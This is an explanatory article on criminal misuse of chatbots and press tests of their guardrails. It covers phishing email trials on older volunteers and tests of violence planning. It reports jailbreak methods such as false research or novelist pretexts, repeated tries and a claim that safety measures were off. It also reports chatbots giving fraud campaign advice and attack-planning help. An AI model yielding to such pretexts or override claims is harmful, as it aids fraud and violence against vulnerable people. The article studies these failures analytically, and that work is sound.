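# Criminal misuse of generative AI and press tests of chatbot safety guardrails

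## How chatbot guardrails work and what counts as criminal misuse

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The abilities that make chatbots useful for writing letters, translating and programming are also useful to criminals.

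*Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines malicious use as any case in which someone causes a system to produce harmful content, disclose sensitive information or follow other instructions that go against its purpose and safeguards. Criminal misuse only partly overlaps with this definition. A user who tricks a chatbot into giving biased answers fits the definition but may not have broken any law. Fraudsters can also prepare a crime by asking for a fluent translation of a message to a victim, a request that may never trigger a safeguard.

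Guardrails are everything developers do to try to stop a model from helping with harm. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. A jailbreak is any wording or technique that gets the model to provide help it is meant to refuse, and a pretext is a false but innocent-sounding reason for asking, such as research or fiction.

### The layers a request passes through

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the usual sequence to Reuters. Filters check the request before it reaches the model. The model then answers or refuses, according to its training. More filters check the answer before it reaches the user. Developers also monitor accounts and ban some of them, which is a slower process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses the name "defense in depth" for the same combination of model training, safeguards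 that block content, and monitoring. The argument for combining layers is that a harmful answer has to get past all of them, and they miss different things.

A filter is usually a classifier, a separate and often smaller model that scores text for signs of forbidden content. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that outputs a verdict (safe or unsafe), the rule at issue and a confidence score. The company running the chatbot decides how to act on the score. It might block a request that the filter flags as cyber-abuse with high confidence, and send a doubtful case to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer.

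Any such score needs a cut-off, and a stricter one blocks more harmful requests but also more innocent ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic chose the cut-offs for a filter system built around a written list of rules. The researchers tried many combinations of cut-offs for the request filter and the answer filter, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while holding false alarms under fixed limits. One limit allowed no more than half a percentage point of extra false alarms on a set of ordinary multi-message conversations. On 5,000 real conversations with Claude, the finished system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is a small increase, but over a million conversations it comes to about 3,800 extra refusals. If few of those users meant harm, most of the people refused were innocent.

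The rules in that experiment concerned chemical weapons, a subject with a distinctive vocabulary and few everyday uses. A filter has far fewer such cues for detecting fraud. Context helps somewhat, because an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor system, whose classifiers therefore judge the whole exchange. A detector that uses little compute first checks the model's internal activity, and a combination of classifiers that uses more compute forms the second stage.

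Developers also train the model, which sits between the filters, to refuse harmful requests. They show it examples of good answers and reward it for responses that human raters prefer, including refusals. In adversarial training, they construct attacks, see which ones succeed, and train the model to handle those. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, draws on an article by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel to explain that the model will probably refuse a question that is statistically close to a forbidden one. Closeness depends on wording and subject, so the model can refuse a crime novelist but answer an offender who asks in unfamiliar terms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this a cat-and-mouse game because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. The report found that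 the success rate of attacks on leading models had been falling but remained relatively high.

In monitoring, software and human investigators watch accounts over time for signs of crime, and the developer can then warn a user, close the account or go to the police. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Reuters that they cut off people they catch using their models for scams. On violence, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is a large or a small share of the dangerous cases. Monitoring can pick up a pattern that no single message reveals, such as one account writing appeals for dozens of different charities, but often only after the chatbot has answered. Bengio and colleagues point out that enforcement can also shut out legitimate safety researchers, and that some forms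 of misuse leave little for a monitor to detect.

### Why the same request can get two different answers

A chatbot can refuse a request in one session and fulfill it in the next, as Reuters reporters found with identical requests for scam emails. This can happen without any change to the guardrails. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely options. If an answer has a 90 percent chance of beginning with an apology, it will begin some other way 10 percent of the time, and the rest of the text follows from that beginning.

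*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models change their response to the same harmful request. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, varying only the temperature and the random starting number. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received more than one label. At the lowest temperature, where the software always picks the most likely option, 5 to 12 percent still did, which Larsen attributes to tiny differences in computer arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling. At the highest temperature, the range was 12 to 24 percent.

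In the one model that Larsen examined by subject, requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable, while about a fifth of those about hacking and nearly nine in ten of those involving copyrighted text were unstable. Outcomes vary most where the line between allowed and forbidden is unclear. Larsen's percentages do not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude, because the four models are far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots and he tested them without a company's filters around them. But commercial chatbots also sample their answers, so the same cause of instability applies to them.

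Because chatbots sample their answers, an offender may get a forbidden answer by repeating a request that was refused. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5 percent, ten tries give a 40 percent chance. A single success in a test therefore proves that the model can produce the forbidden answer but is weak evidence of how often it does, and a single refusal is equally weak evidence of safety.

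### Refusals, usefulness and the problem of intent

Refusing every request would make a chatbot safe but leave it with no users. Willner told Reuters that the defences against fraud are "deeply imperfect" partly because companies balance too much enforcement against too little to keep their products competitive. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users. The GAO likewise found that developers have more incentive to improve performance than to address security problems such as malicious use.

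Even without competitive pressure, a developer would still have to decide which requests are harmful, and the text often does not settle it. For example, an email that describes a charity for lonely pensioners and invites the reader to click a link is fundraising if the charity exists and phishing if it does not. Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link, giving up information or sending money. The wording can be identical in both cases, and neither the filters nor the model can check where the link leads or what the sender plans to do.

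In practice a model trained to refuse relies on cues in the wording. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, show how brittle this is with a pair of technical questions about fireworks materials. The company's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other, although both asked for the same information. Their remedy is to judge the answer instead of guessing at the person. During training, one score *s* between 0 and 1 measures how well a response keeps to the safety rules and another score *h*, also between 0 and 1, measures how helpful it is. The model's reward is the product:

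*r* = *h* × *s*

A detailed but dangerous answer has an *s* of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but has a low *h*, so it gets little reward. For a borderline request, a general answer without operational detail often gets the highest reward. For example, if a user asks how car thieves work, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods. If the user states a wish to do harm, the model should refuse to give even that overview.

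Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using a sample of about 9,000 safety-related requests sent to ChatGPT. The new method gave safer answers to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, and did about as well as the old one on openly malicious requests. The approach suits subjects such as biology, where more detail makes an answer more dangerous. It helps less with the charity email, which contains no dangerous detail to leave out. Models also remain sensitive to wording. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on the same task under benign, ambiguous and malicious framings, found that models with good average scores still changed their behaviour after minor rephrasing.

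### Hosted, open-weight and uncensored models

Only a hosted chatbot, which runs on the developer's own computers, has all of these layers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and run the model privately. The download includes the trained refusals but not the developer's filters or account monitoring, and the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues stress that open-weight models also bring benefits, including cheap research, adaptation to minority languages and the ability to keep sensitive data at home. They estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

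An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered to remove its refusals, either by further training or by suppressing the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. 10a Labs's *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. Others had republished these in 8,164 compressed versions, many small enough to run on a home computer, so deleting an original leaves other copies available. The number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool that reduced the work to a single command appeared in late 2025.

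*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier counted 11,598 uncensored models, but it used a looser definition that included models that never had safeguards to remove. One of these was a general-purpose model with over 19 million downloads. Neither figure shows how many criminals use these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 25 percent of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

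Dark AI refers to chatbots, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, that sellers market to criminals as free of restrictions. The term describes how these chatbots are marketed more than how they work. Lin and colleagues cite a study of 212 malicious services that identified only eight underlying models, and some of the services used uncensored ones. If a hosted chatbot refuses a request, an offender can therefore turn to an uncensored model, though this takes some effort and the model is usually weaker.

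### The offences, and four questions about them

Criminal misuse of generative AI falls mainly into five categories. Chatbots are the obvious tool for some of these offences, while others depend on audio and image generators.

- **Fraud and phishing.** Offenders use models to write messages, translate them and keep up conversations with victims.
- **Impersonation.** A cloned voice or faked video poses as a relative in trouble or a company director ordering a payment. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time.
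- **Hacking and extortion.** Models can find weaknesses in software and write malicious code, which offenders may use to steal data or demand payment.
- **Sexual images.** Offenders make fake intimate pictures of real people without consent, or material that depicts the abuse of children.
- **Planning violence.** A user seeks help with weapons, targets or tactics.

News coverage often infers a wave of AI-driven crime from the fact that a chatbot will write a scam email, without addressing four separate questions that each need their own kind of evidence.

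1. **Will the model answer?** Journalists' trials and planned adversarial testing, or red-teaming, address this.
2. **Does the answer help?** The measure is uplift: how much better an offender does with the model than with a search engine, a template or an accomplice. Finding out takes a comparison.
3. **Do criminals use it?** Companies' reports of banned accounts, court cases and criminal forums bear on this, though all of them miss the offenders whom nobody caught or overheard.
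4. **Does crime grow as a result?** This requires crime figures and some way to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. Bengio and colleagues report strong evidence that criminal groups use AI in cyberattacks, and still regard its effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks as uncertain.

A chatbot can comply with a criminal's request without increasing crime. Suppose a gang already sends a million fake bank notices a month, using text copied from a real bank. One member asks a chatbot for a new version and gets it on the first attempt. The new notice draws as many clicks as the old one, but the gang steals no more than before because it is limited by the number of bank accounts it controls for receiving stolen money.

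## Press tests of fraud and phishing

In a press test, journalists, alone or with partners, ask publicly available chatbots for help with a crime and report the answers. Phishing suits this method because a reporter can judge a scam email without technical knowledge, and the email does no harm if it isn't sent. Most such tests stop once the chatbot has written the message, so they don't show whether it would have fooled anyone. The main exception is a Reuters investigation published in September 2025, in which reporters and a Harvard researcher also sent some of the chatbot-written emails to older volunteers.

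### Early tests

For CNET's *It's Scary Easy to Use ChatGPT to Write Phishing Emails* (2023), a reporter asked ChatGPT for a phishing email and got a stern lecture. When the reporter rephrased the request, the chatbot wrote a very convincing message.

Two British tests later that year had similar results. In October 2023, researchers at the consumer organisation Which? tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, for *ChatGPT and Bard risk enabling new wave of convincing scams*. Both chatbots refused to write a phishing email posing as the payment company PayPal, but wrote a polished PayPal security alert when the researchers described the message without naming the crime. Bard included genuine advice on securing an account, which a fraudster could delete. Ramsey reported in *Are AI chatbots risking a new wave of convincing scams?* that a first round in May had given similar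 results, although the newer version of ChatGPT took more prompting. In a survey of 1,235 Which? members, 54 percent said they looked for bad spelling and grammar to spot a scam, but messages written by a chatbot don't have these errors.

PayPal does send its customers security alerts, so the text the chatbots wrote had an honest use. The test showed how much their refusals depended on wording. Bard complied as soon as the request no longer contained the word "phishing". ChatGPT still refused that request, and complied only after the researchers asked for an ordinary email and then told it what the email should say.

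BBC News' *ChatGPT tool could be abused by scammers and hackers* (2023) tested a paid feature that let customers build their own version of ChatGPT without programming. Journalists told their version to write manipulative messages, gave it material on deceiving people, and asked it for five well-known kinds of scam. They sent none of the results. The custom version mostly complied, while the public ChatGPT mostly refused. Experts told BBC News that OpenAI was moderating the custom versions less rigorously, which would mean that the guardrails varied within one company's product.

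### The Reuters test

Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, by Steve Stecklow and Poppy McPherson, tested six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek. The reporters worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who had already run phishing trials on university students. Their imagined victims were older people, a group that suffers heavily from online fraud. In 2024, Americans aged 60 and over told the FBI they had lost about $4.9 billion.

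Most of the chatbots refused most requests that made the criminal purpose plain. Grok was an exception, though it sometimes refused too. It wrote an email for an invented charity for lonely pensioners, warned the reporter not to use it in the real world, and then offered a more urgent ending without being asked. Gemini also answered one request that used the word "phishing", and labelled the result as educational.

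The refusals did not last long. All six chatbots wrote deceptive emails after the reporters claimed to be researchers studying phishing or novelists writing about a scam operation, or sometimes just persisted. In one conversation, Meta AI refused twice, then complied when the reporter repeated the pretext it had just rejected, without adding any new information. GPT-5, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, first replied that emails of this kind were a scam that could cause real harm. After a polite plea, it wrote three fundraising emails for a fictional charity, with places for links.

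ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek wrote fake demands for unpaid tax from the US Internal Revenue Service and fake text messages from large banks. Each chatbot first refused, saying the request was unethical or illegal, but complied when the reporter called it research.

In a separate trial, Heiding told DeepSeek that its safety measures no longer applied. DeepSeek shows users its intermediate reasoning, and here the displayed text began with a decision not to write a phishing email, went back and forth, and ended with a decision to follow the instruction. The email threatened older people with the loss of their state pension payments unless they paid a fee within a day. The user's statement had overridden the developer's rule, although nothing indicated that the user had any authority over DeepSeek's safety measures.

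Some of these answers are worse than others. The case for refusing GPT-5's three charity emails rests on what the user had asked for just before. A false tax demand with a two-day deadline has far fewer honest uses than a charity email. One of them is staff training. According to Proofpoint's *Data from 2024 Phishing Tests Reveals How Human-Targeted Threats Are Evolving*, the security company's clients sent their own employees more than 212 million simulated phishing messages in 2024. A chatbot that refused every such request would turn away people who write these tests for a living, but one that accepted any claim to be a researcher would also help anyone willing to lie.

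### Different answers to the same request

Reporters also got contradictory answers from the same chatbot. Grok refused to write an email persuading older people to hand over their life savings, calling it unethical and illegal. A few minutes later, in a new session, it answered the same request with an email asking for bank details and a Social Security number. ChatGPT and Meta AI also refused a request that used the novelist pretext, then granted it in new sessions. Claude and Gemini refused that request every time.

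Gemini was less consistent on another subject. One journalist who claimed to research phishing asked it for an email about saving money on energy, and it refused. A colleague made a similar request on the same day and got a message about a government-backed discount. The difference in wording or chance may explain the different results. The Grok case is easier to interpret because the wording stayed the same and only the session changed. The random sampling of answers described in the previous section is enough to produce such a reversal.

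Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the California non-profit CivAI, compared training a model to training a dog, because a developer cannot give the model a rule book and be sure how it will behave afterwards. This inconsistency is a reason to distrust rankings based on press tests. Claude resisted the novelist pretext but still wrote one of the emails that a volunteer later clicked. Reuters published striking exchanges but did not report how many times it tested each chatbot or how often each refused, so its investigation shows that all six could fail but not how often each did.

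### Advice on running a campaign

Besides writing an email, criminals have to choose when to send it, set up a website behind the link and keep the victim from noticing too soon. The reporters also asked about these steps, and Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave detailed advice on carrying out a fraud from start to finish. All four suggested links to fake websites. ChatGPT supplied sample addresses, including one that imitated Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Meta AI wrote that such sites can collect personal data for identity theft. DeepSeek added a step, which it called a cover-up, to delay victims from realising what has happened.

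Gemini gave advice on when older people were likely to be reading their email. Kathy Stokes, who runs a fraud-prevention service at AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, called this "beyond disturbing" and said it generally matched what victims report.

This part of the test comes closer to assisting a crime than the emails do, because the questions are about running the operation, not just writing a message. It is also harder to assess, because even accurate advice may add little if the same points appear in any guide to email marketing or in public warnings about scams. The reporters did not compare the chatbots' plans with what a beginner could find through a search engine, and nobody tried to carry the plans out. Former workers at scam compounds, the guarded sites in Southeast Asia where gangs run online fraud, told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT. They described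 using it for everyday writing tasks (translation, role-play and replies to victims), not for campaign plans like these.

### The companies' replies

Google made the only specific change. After Reuters described the results, the company said that the phishing answers broke its policies and that it had retrained Gemini and added safeguards against them. It declined to give details. Reuters did not retest Gemini as part of the investigation, which therefore does not show whether the change worked or whether it stopped more than the reporters' particular requests.

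Google had described its policy in almost the same words two years earlier, when it responded to Which? about the first round of Bard tests and promised to keep improving its guardrails. A lack of published policies was evidently not the problem in either year.

OpenAI declined to comment on the test results, though a spokeswoman pointed to its several layers of safety. The company already knew of the weakness. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had described the model as useful for drafting phishing emails and said that the company had trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who helped test GPT-4 in 2022, told Reuters that he found it frustrating that he and others had not been able to do more.

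Anthropic replied that its usage policy forbids phishing. Meta called the problem an industry-wide challenge and said it continued to test its models. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on monitoring accounts and banning scammers. A short press test can hardly examine these measures, because a reporter who obtains one scam email looks much like a curious user. The test therefore shows that refusals and the filters around them failed, but it gives little evidence of whether a gang using the same chatbot for a month would keep its account.

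### A count of 240 requests

The paper that came out of the same project supplies some of the numbers that the news story lacks. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 40 requests to each of six models, 240 in all. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The 40 requests fell into four groups of ten:

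- openly criminal requests with no excuse
- requests with a research pretext that invoked an institution's authority
- requests for a manipulative message with no stated criminal purpose
- requests that told the model its safety measures were off

The researchers wrote a few example requests by hand and used a version of Grok 4 to generate variations. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each request and answer whether the tested model had complied. A phishing email counted as compliance even if the answer carried a warning or an educational label. Vague or purely defensive advice counted as a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which the tested model gave the forbidden help.

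GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to comply. The other four models each complied with at least 70 percent of requests in at least one group. These results agree with the news investigation's broad finding, but they come from a fixed list of requests instead of a reporter's selection. Heiding and Lermen add that a model that refuses only some of the time offers little protection, because users can rerun or slightly alter a request.

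The figures for single groups are rough because each rests on ten requests. Seven successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 89 percent, so the order of the weaker models is uncertain. Each request was also run only once, at a setting that allows some randomness, so a second run would have changed some of the verdicts.

The third group included messages with no sign of crime in them, such as a relative's plea for money, which a screenwriter or an actual relative might want. The grading instructions still counted willingness to write a deceptive message aimed at vulnerable people as a failure. A model can therefore score badly in this group for treating an ambiguous request as legitimate, which is a different fault from obeying an openly criminal one. The grader was a language model from the same family as one of the models tested, and the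 paper reports no check of its verdicts against human judges.

The researchers also used the companies' programming interfaces, whereas the reporters mainly tested chatbots as the public uses them. The company behind an app can add its own instructions and filters, so results from the two settings can differ. Gemini's results did differ somewhat. It consistently refused the novelist request in the press test, but *Jailbreaking AI Models to Phish Elderly Victims*, a blog post about the project, reports that simple jailbreaks worked well against Gemini and Meta's models.

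Some safeguards failed without a jailbreak. In one exchange that Heiding and Lermen reproduce, the request to Meta AI stated outright that the goal was to take people's money. The chatbot wrote the email without refusing or giving a warning, and the researchers sent it to volunteers.

### Twelve clicks

The second experiment tested whether the emails worked. The reporters and Heiding examined several dozen emails from five of the chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. They left out Gemini because the number of volunteers was small. They recruited 108 unpaid volunteers through a large retirement community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. The volunteers agreed to take part in a study of behaviour with emails. A Harvard ethics committee approved the plan.

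Each volunteer received one to three of the emails, each with a unique link that let the researchers record a click. Anyone who clicked saw a page that explained the study and asked some questions. Nobody lost money or gave away bank details.

Twelve of the 108 recipients, or 11 percent, clicked a link. One of them, Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, opened a link about a discount programme in an email written by Meta AI. He told Reuters that he did not need a discount and could not explain why he had clicked. The previous Christmas he had given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank had blocked the charge.

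With so few clicks, chance could have changed the measured rate considerably. The 95 percent interval, the range of true rates that fits the data reasonably well, runs from about 6.5 to 18 percent. This interval assumes that the volunteers resemble a random sample of older people, which they do not, because they were members of two Californian organisations.

Comparisons between chatbots are weaker still. Eight of the clicks came from 91 Meta AI emails, three from 83 Grok emails and one from 22 Claude emails. The 40 emails from DeepSeek and the 33 from ChatGPT drew none. (These counts add up to 269 emails, one more than the total in the paper, a discrepancy too small to matter.) ChatGPT's result could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that its phishing emails are harmless. If every email had the same 4.5 percent chance of success, a batch of 33 would draw no clicks about 22 percent of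 the time. Reuters warned readers that the study was not a comparison of the five chatbots.

### Eleven percent of people, 4.5 percent of emails

Reuters compared the 11 percent with Proofpoint's finding that 5.8 percent of the simulated phishing emails its clients sent to their employees in 2024 had succeeded. The 11 percent is a share of people, most of whom had more than one chance to click, whereas Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails. The comparison therefore does not establish that the chatbots' emails worked about twice as well as ordinary ones.

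The volunteers received 268 emails, about two and a half each, and clicked on 12. That is a rate of 4.5 percent per email, with a confidence interval of about 2.6 to 7.7 percent. The rate is slightly below the 5.8 percent, but the difference is well within the range of chance.

The workplace click rate can also be converted to a rate per person. If each email succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then a person who receives *k* emails clicks at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With *q* at 5.8 percent and *k* at 2.5, that is about 14 percent. At that rate, around 15 of the 108 volunteers would have clicked, compared with the 12 who clicked on the chatbots' emails.

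Proofpoint itself gives a slightly lower average for 2024, 4.93 percent across all its clients' tests. The choice of figure makes no difference to the conclusion:

| | Per email | Per person, at about 2.5 emails each |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' emails, older volunteers | 4.5% | 11% |
| Workplace tests, average in the news report | 5.8% | about 14% (calculated) |
| Workplace tests, average from the company | 4.93% | about 12% (calculated) |

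The two workplace averages may differ because of the mix of tests. The company's average includes tests that people fail by typing a password (2.46 percent failed) or opening an attachment (6.59 percent). Removing these, and weighting by how often clients used each type, leaves a failure rate of roughly 6 percent for the most common type, which people fail by clicking a link. That rate is close to the other average, 5.8 percent, and this type of test most resembles the trial in California.

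None of this proves that the chatbots' emails were worse than human ones, because employees at work and retirees at home are too different for the workplace figure to be more than a rough guide. Many employees have been trained to recognise phishing, which should lower their rate. If the retired volunteers had no such training, the comparison makes the chatbots' emails look better than they should. But the retirees may be more careful, or read less of their email.

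### What pushes the figure up or down

The most serious gap in the design is the lack of a group that received emails written by people. Without one, researchers cannot tell how much of the 11 percent is due to AI, although the gap does not bias the figure itself. A scammer's old template might have drawn in 5 percent of the volunteers or 20 percent. Closing the gap would have taken a far larger trial. To distinguish reliably between true rates of 4.5 and 5.8 percent per email, researchers would need roughly 4,500 emails in each group, about 17 times as many as this study sent altogether.

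Selection pushes the figure up. The nine emails were the most persuasive of several dozen, so an average email from the same chatbots would probably have done worse. In the workplace tests, Proofpoint found an average failure rate of 4.93 percent but a rate of 40.37 percent for the most deceptive template, which shows how much the choice of message can matter. The reporters defended the selection by saying that a gang would do the same. That is fair for a careful gang, but it means that part of the success came from the people who chose the emails. *Jailbreaking AI Models to Phish Elderly Victims* reports that the best of the nine got about 9 percent of its recipients to click. Each email went to roughly 30 people on average, so that would be about three clicks.

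The volunteers knew they were in an email study, which probably lowered the figure. Heiding and Lermen argue that this knowledge may have made people more cautious, as may receiving several messages within a few days, and they conclude that the trial could understate the real danger. But people who have agreed to receive emails from a university study may assume the emails are safe, or may click to be helpful. No one measured either effect. Recruiting through a computer club may also have lowered the figure, if its members are more comfortable online than other people their age.

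Clicking a link also does not necessarily lead to losing money. The paper describes the 12 volunteers who clicked as "compromised", but a real victim would still have had to enter card details or send money, and a bank might have stopped the payment, as Gan's did. Among the workplace tests, those that required people to type in their details had half the average failure rate. If that pattern held for the volunteers, perhaps five or six of the 12 would have entered their details.

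The trial still showed, as earlier press tests could not, that emails from public chatbots could get older people to click at a rate within the ordinary range for simulated phishing. Some of those emails were obtained with very simple pretexts. Such emails may be a large improvement for a fraudster who writes poor English, but may be no improvement for one who already has a good template.

### After the investigation

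Heiding and Lermen argue that companies' voluntary efforts against misuse are inconsistent, and that governments should consider making monitoring for misuse compulsory, with possible civil liability for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. Reuters noted that US state and federal measures instead generally target the people who commit AI-assisted fraud. A new Texas law, for instance, makes it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages but does not hold the companies that provide the tools liable.

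Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona cited the study in a request to the Senate's Special Committee on Aging, according to *Jailbreaking AI Models to Phish Elderly Victims*. Think Global Health's *Helping Older Adults Navigate AI Scams* describes his letter, in which he urged an examination of how chatbots and AI companions affect older adults.

No news organisation appears to have repeated the fraud test on the models of late 2026. The closest successor is a government test from November 2026. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that GAO investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms. The investigators asked for plans to attack an electrical grid and build an explosive, not for scam emails. The published results on fraud therefore describe the chatbots of 2025. A few days of testing could settle whether the same simple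 pretexts still work on their successors.

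## Press and watchdog tests of violence and weapons

Testers can't try out a chatbot's plan for a bombing the way Reuters and Heiding tried out scam emails on volunteers, so they have to judge the text itself. The main tests of 2025 and 2026 used different standards. CNN and a campaign group looked at whether chatbots would help a user who seemed dangerous. NBC News counted how often a single jailbreak worked. GAO, the US government watchdog, had experts assess whether an attacker could carry out the chatbots' plans.

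### Ten chatbots and a dangerous-seeming teenager

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, ran its test with CNN and published the results in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. The scenarios, set in the United States and the European Union, covered school attacks, assassinations and bombings, according to the executive summary copied in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

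The violence tests included warning signs, whereas reporters in the fraud tests often gave the chatbot an innocent reason for asking. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* (2026) describes conversations that began with grievance and distress and gradually moved towards planning. The messages also contained clues to extremist beliefs, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The testers then asked about places and weapons. The whole conversation gave a chatbot much better evidence of bad intent than a request for a charity email did.

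Most of the chatbots tested helped plan violent attacks. AI Productivity's *Study: 8 of 10 AI Chatbots Helped Teens Plan Violent Attacks* reports that of 720 responses, 75.8 percent (about 546) gave practical help and 18.9 percent (about 136) were direct refusals. The remaining 38 or so did neither.

ASIS International reports that Perplexity helped in 100 percent of its responses and Meta AI in 97 percent. Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76 percent of its responses, often adding details of a crisis helpline, while My AI did not reliably discourage violence. The researchers called Character.AI "uniquely unsafe" because it sometimes encouraged violence as well as failing to refuse.

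A chatbot can do harm by encouraging violence, even if the user learns nothing new from it. The Christchurch Call Foundation, set up after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has built a separate test for this danger. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes how the foundation tested 11 chatbots for the risk that they would help to radicalise a user who came to them with a grievance.

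### What "eight in ten" means

The Center's headline finding, which beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces, was that eight in ten chatbots were "regularly willing" to assist, meaning that they helped in more than half of their responses. This threshold would put a chatbot that helped 51 percent of the time in the same group as Perplexity but pass one that helped 49 percent of the time. The other two chatbots did not always refuse, and even Claude failed to discourage the user in about a quarter of its responses.

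If the researchers divided the 720 responses evenly, each chatbot gave 72, or four for each of the 18 scenarios that Engadget and eWeek mention. (AI Productivity counts nine scenarios, which would fit if each had an American and a European version.) For a chatbot that helped in exactly half of 72 independent responses, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 39 to 61 percent. But responses to the same scenario are not independent, since they share much of the same story. If the four responses to a scenario always came out the same way, each chatbot would have only 18 independent results, and the interval would widen to between 29 and 71 percent. Perplexity and Meta AI are far above 50 percent on either assumption, but a chatbot near 50 percent could easily have fallen on the other side of it.

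Gizmodo called the findings "limited in their scope and statistical rigor", though still worrying. In its petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, the Center cites this research and asks supporters to press lawmakers for action. This campaign gives the Center an interest in choosing scenarios and a scoring rule that produce a striking number, though that is no reason to dismiss the counts.

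A more basic objection to the scoring rule is that it can count an answer as a failure even if the answer gives an attacker nothing new. eWeek mentions, for example, that ChatGPT provided a map of a high-school campus. Schools publish such maps for parents and visitors, so the imaginary attacker may have gained nothing from it. The answer still failed this test, which measured whether chatbots reacted to signs of danger, not how much their answers added to an attacker's abilities. A librarian would likewise be wrong to give a floor plan to a boy who had just talked about attacking the building, even if the same plan hung by the entrance.

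eWeek also reports that chatbots often became more dangerous as a conversation went on, and suggests that safeguards weaken over long exchanges. The test cannot separate that explanation from a simpler one. The questions about places and weapons came after the conversation had turned towards planning, so the later answers had more opportunity to do harm whatever the length of the exchange. To find out whether length matters, researchers would have to put the same last question to a chatbot with and without the earlier messages.

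Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, found a much lower rate. It put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, and about a third of them gave answers it judged helpful to terrorists. *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, cites both tests. The tests used different models, requests and definitions of help, so the gap between eight in ten and one in three does not measure progress or decline, and neither figure represents chatbots in general.

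### From eight to ten

In May 2026 Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, published *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning*. The post reports that a Mindgard researcher got the other two chatbots, Claude and My AI, to produce guidance on school shootings and explosives. Mindgard's business depends on companies believing that their chatbots are easy to break, and the post presents the result dramatically.

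The "ten out of ten" figure combines results from two different tests. CNN and the Center imitated a troubled teenager, while Mindgard's researcher was a professional who manipulated the chatbots and had broken many models before. A chatbot can be fairly safe with the teenager and still fail against the professional. Mindgard also describes Claude and My AI as the two chatbots that gave no such advice in the earlier test, although they had refused in most cases, not all. Mindgard showed that Claude could produce the plan, but not how often it would. The researcher regenerated Claude's answer a few times before getting the plan, and the post gives no count of failed attempts.

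The My AI result is harder to dismiss. The researcher first used a long, elaborate attack, then found that one or two messages were enough to get a less detailed answer. If that is right, a user who knew the trick could get such an answer without a professional's patience. Mindgard withheld the exact wording.
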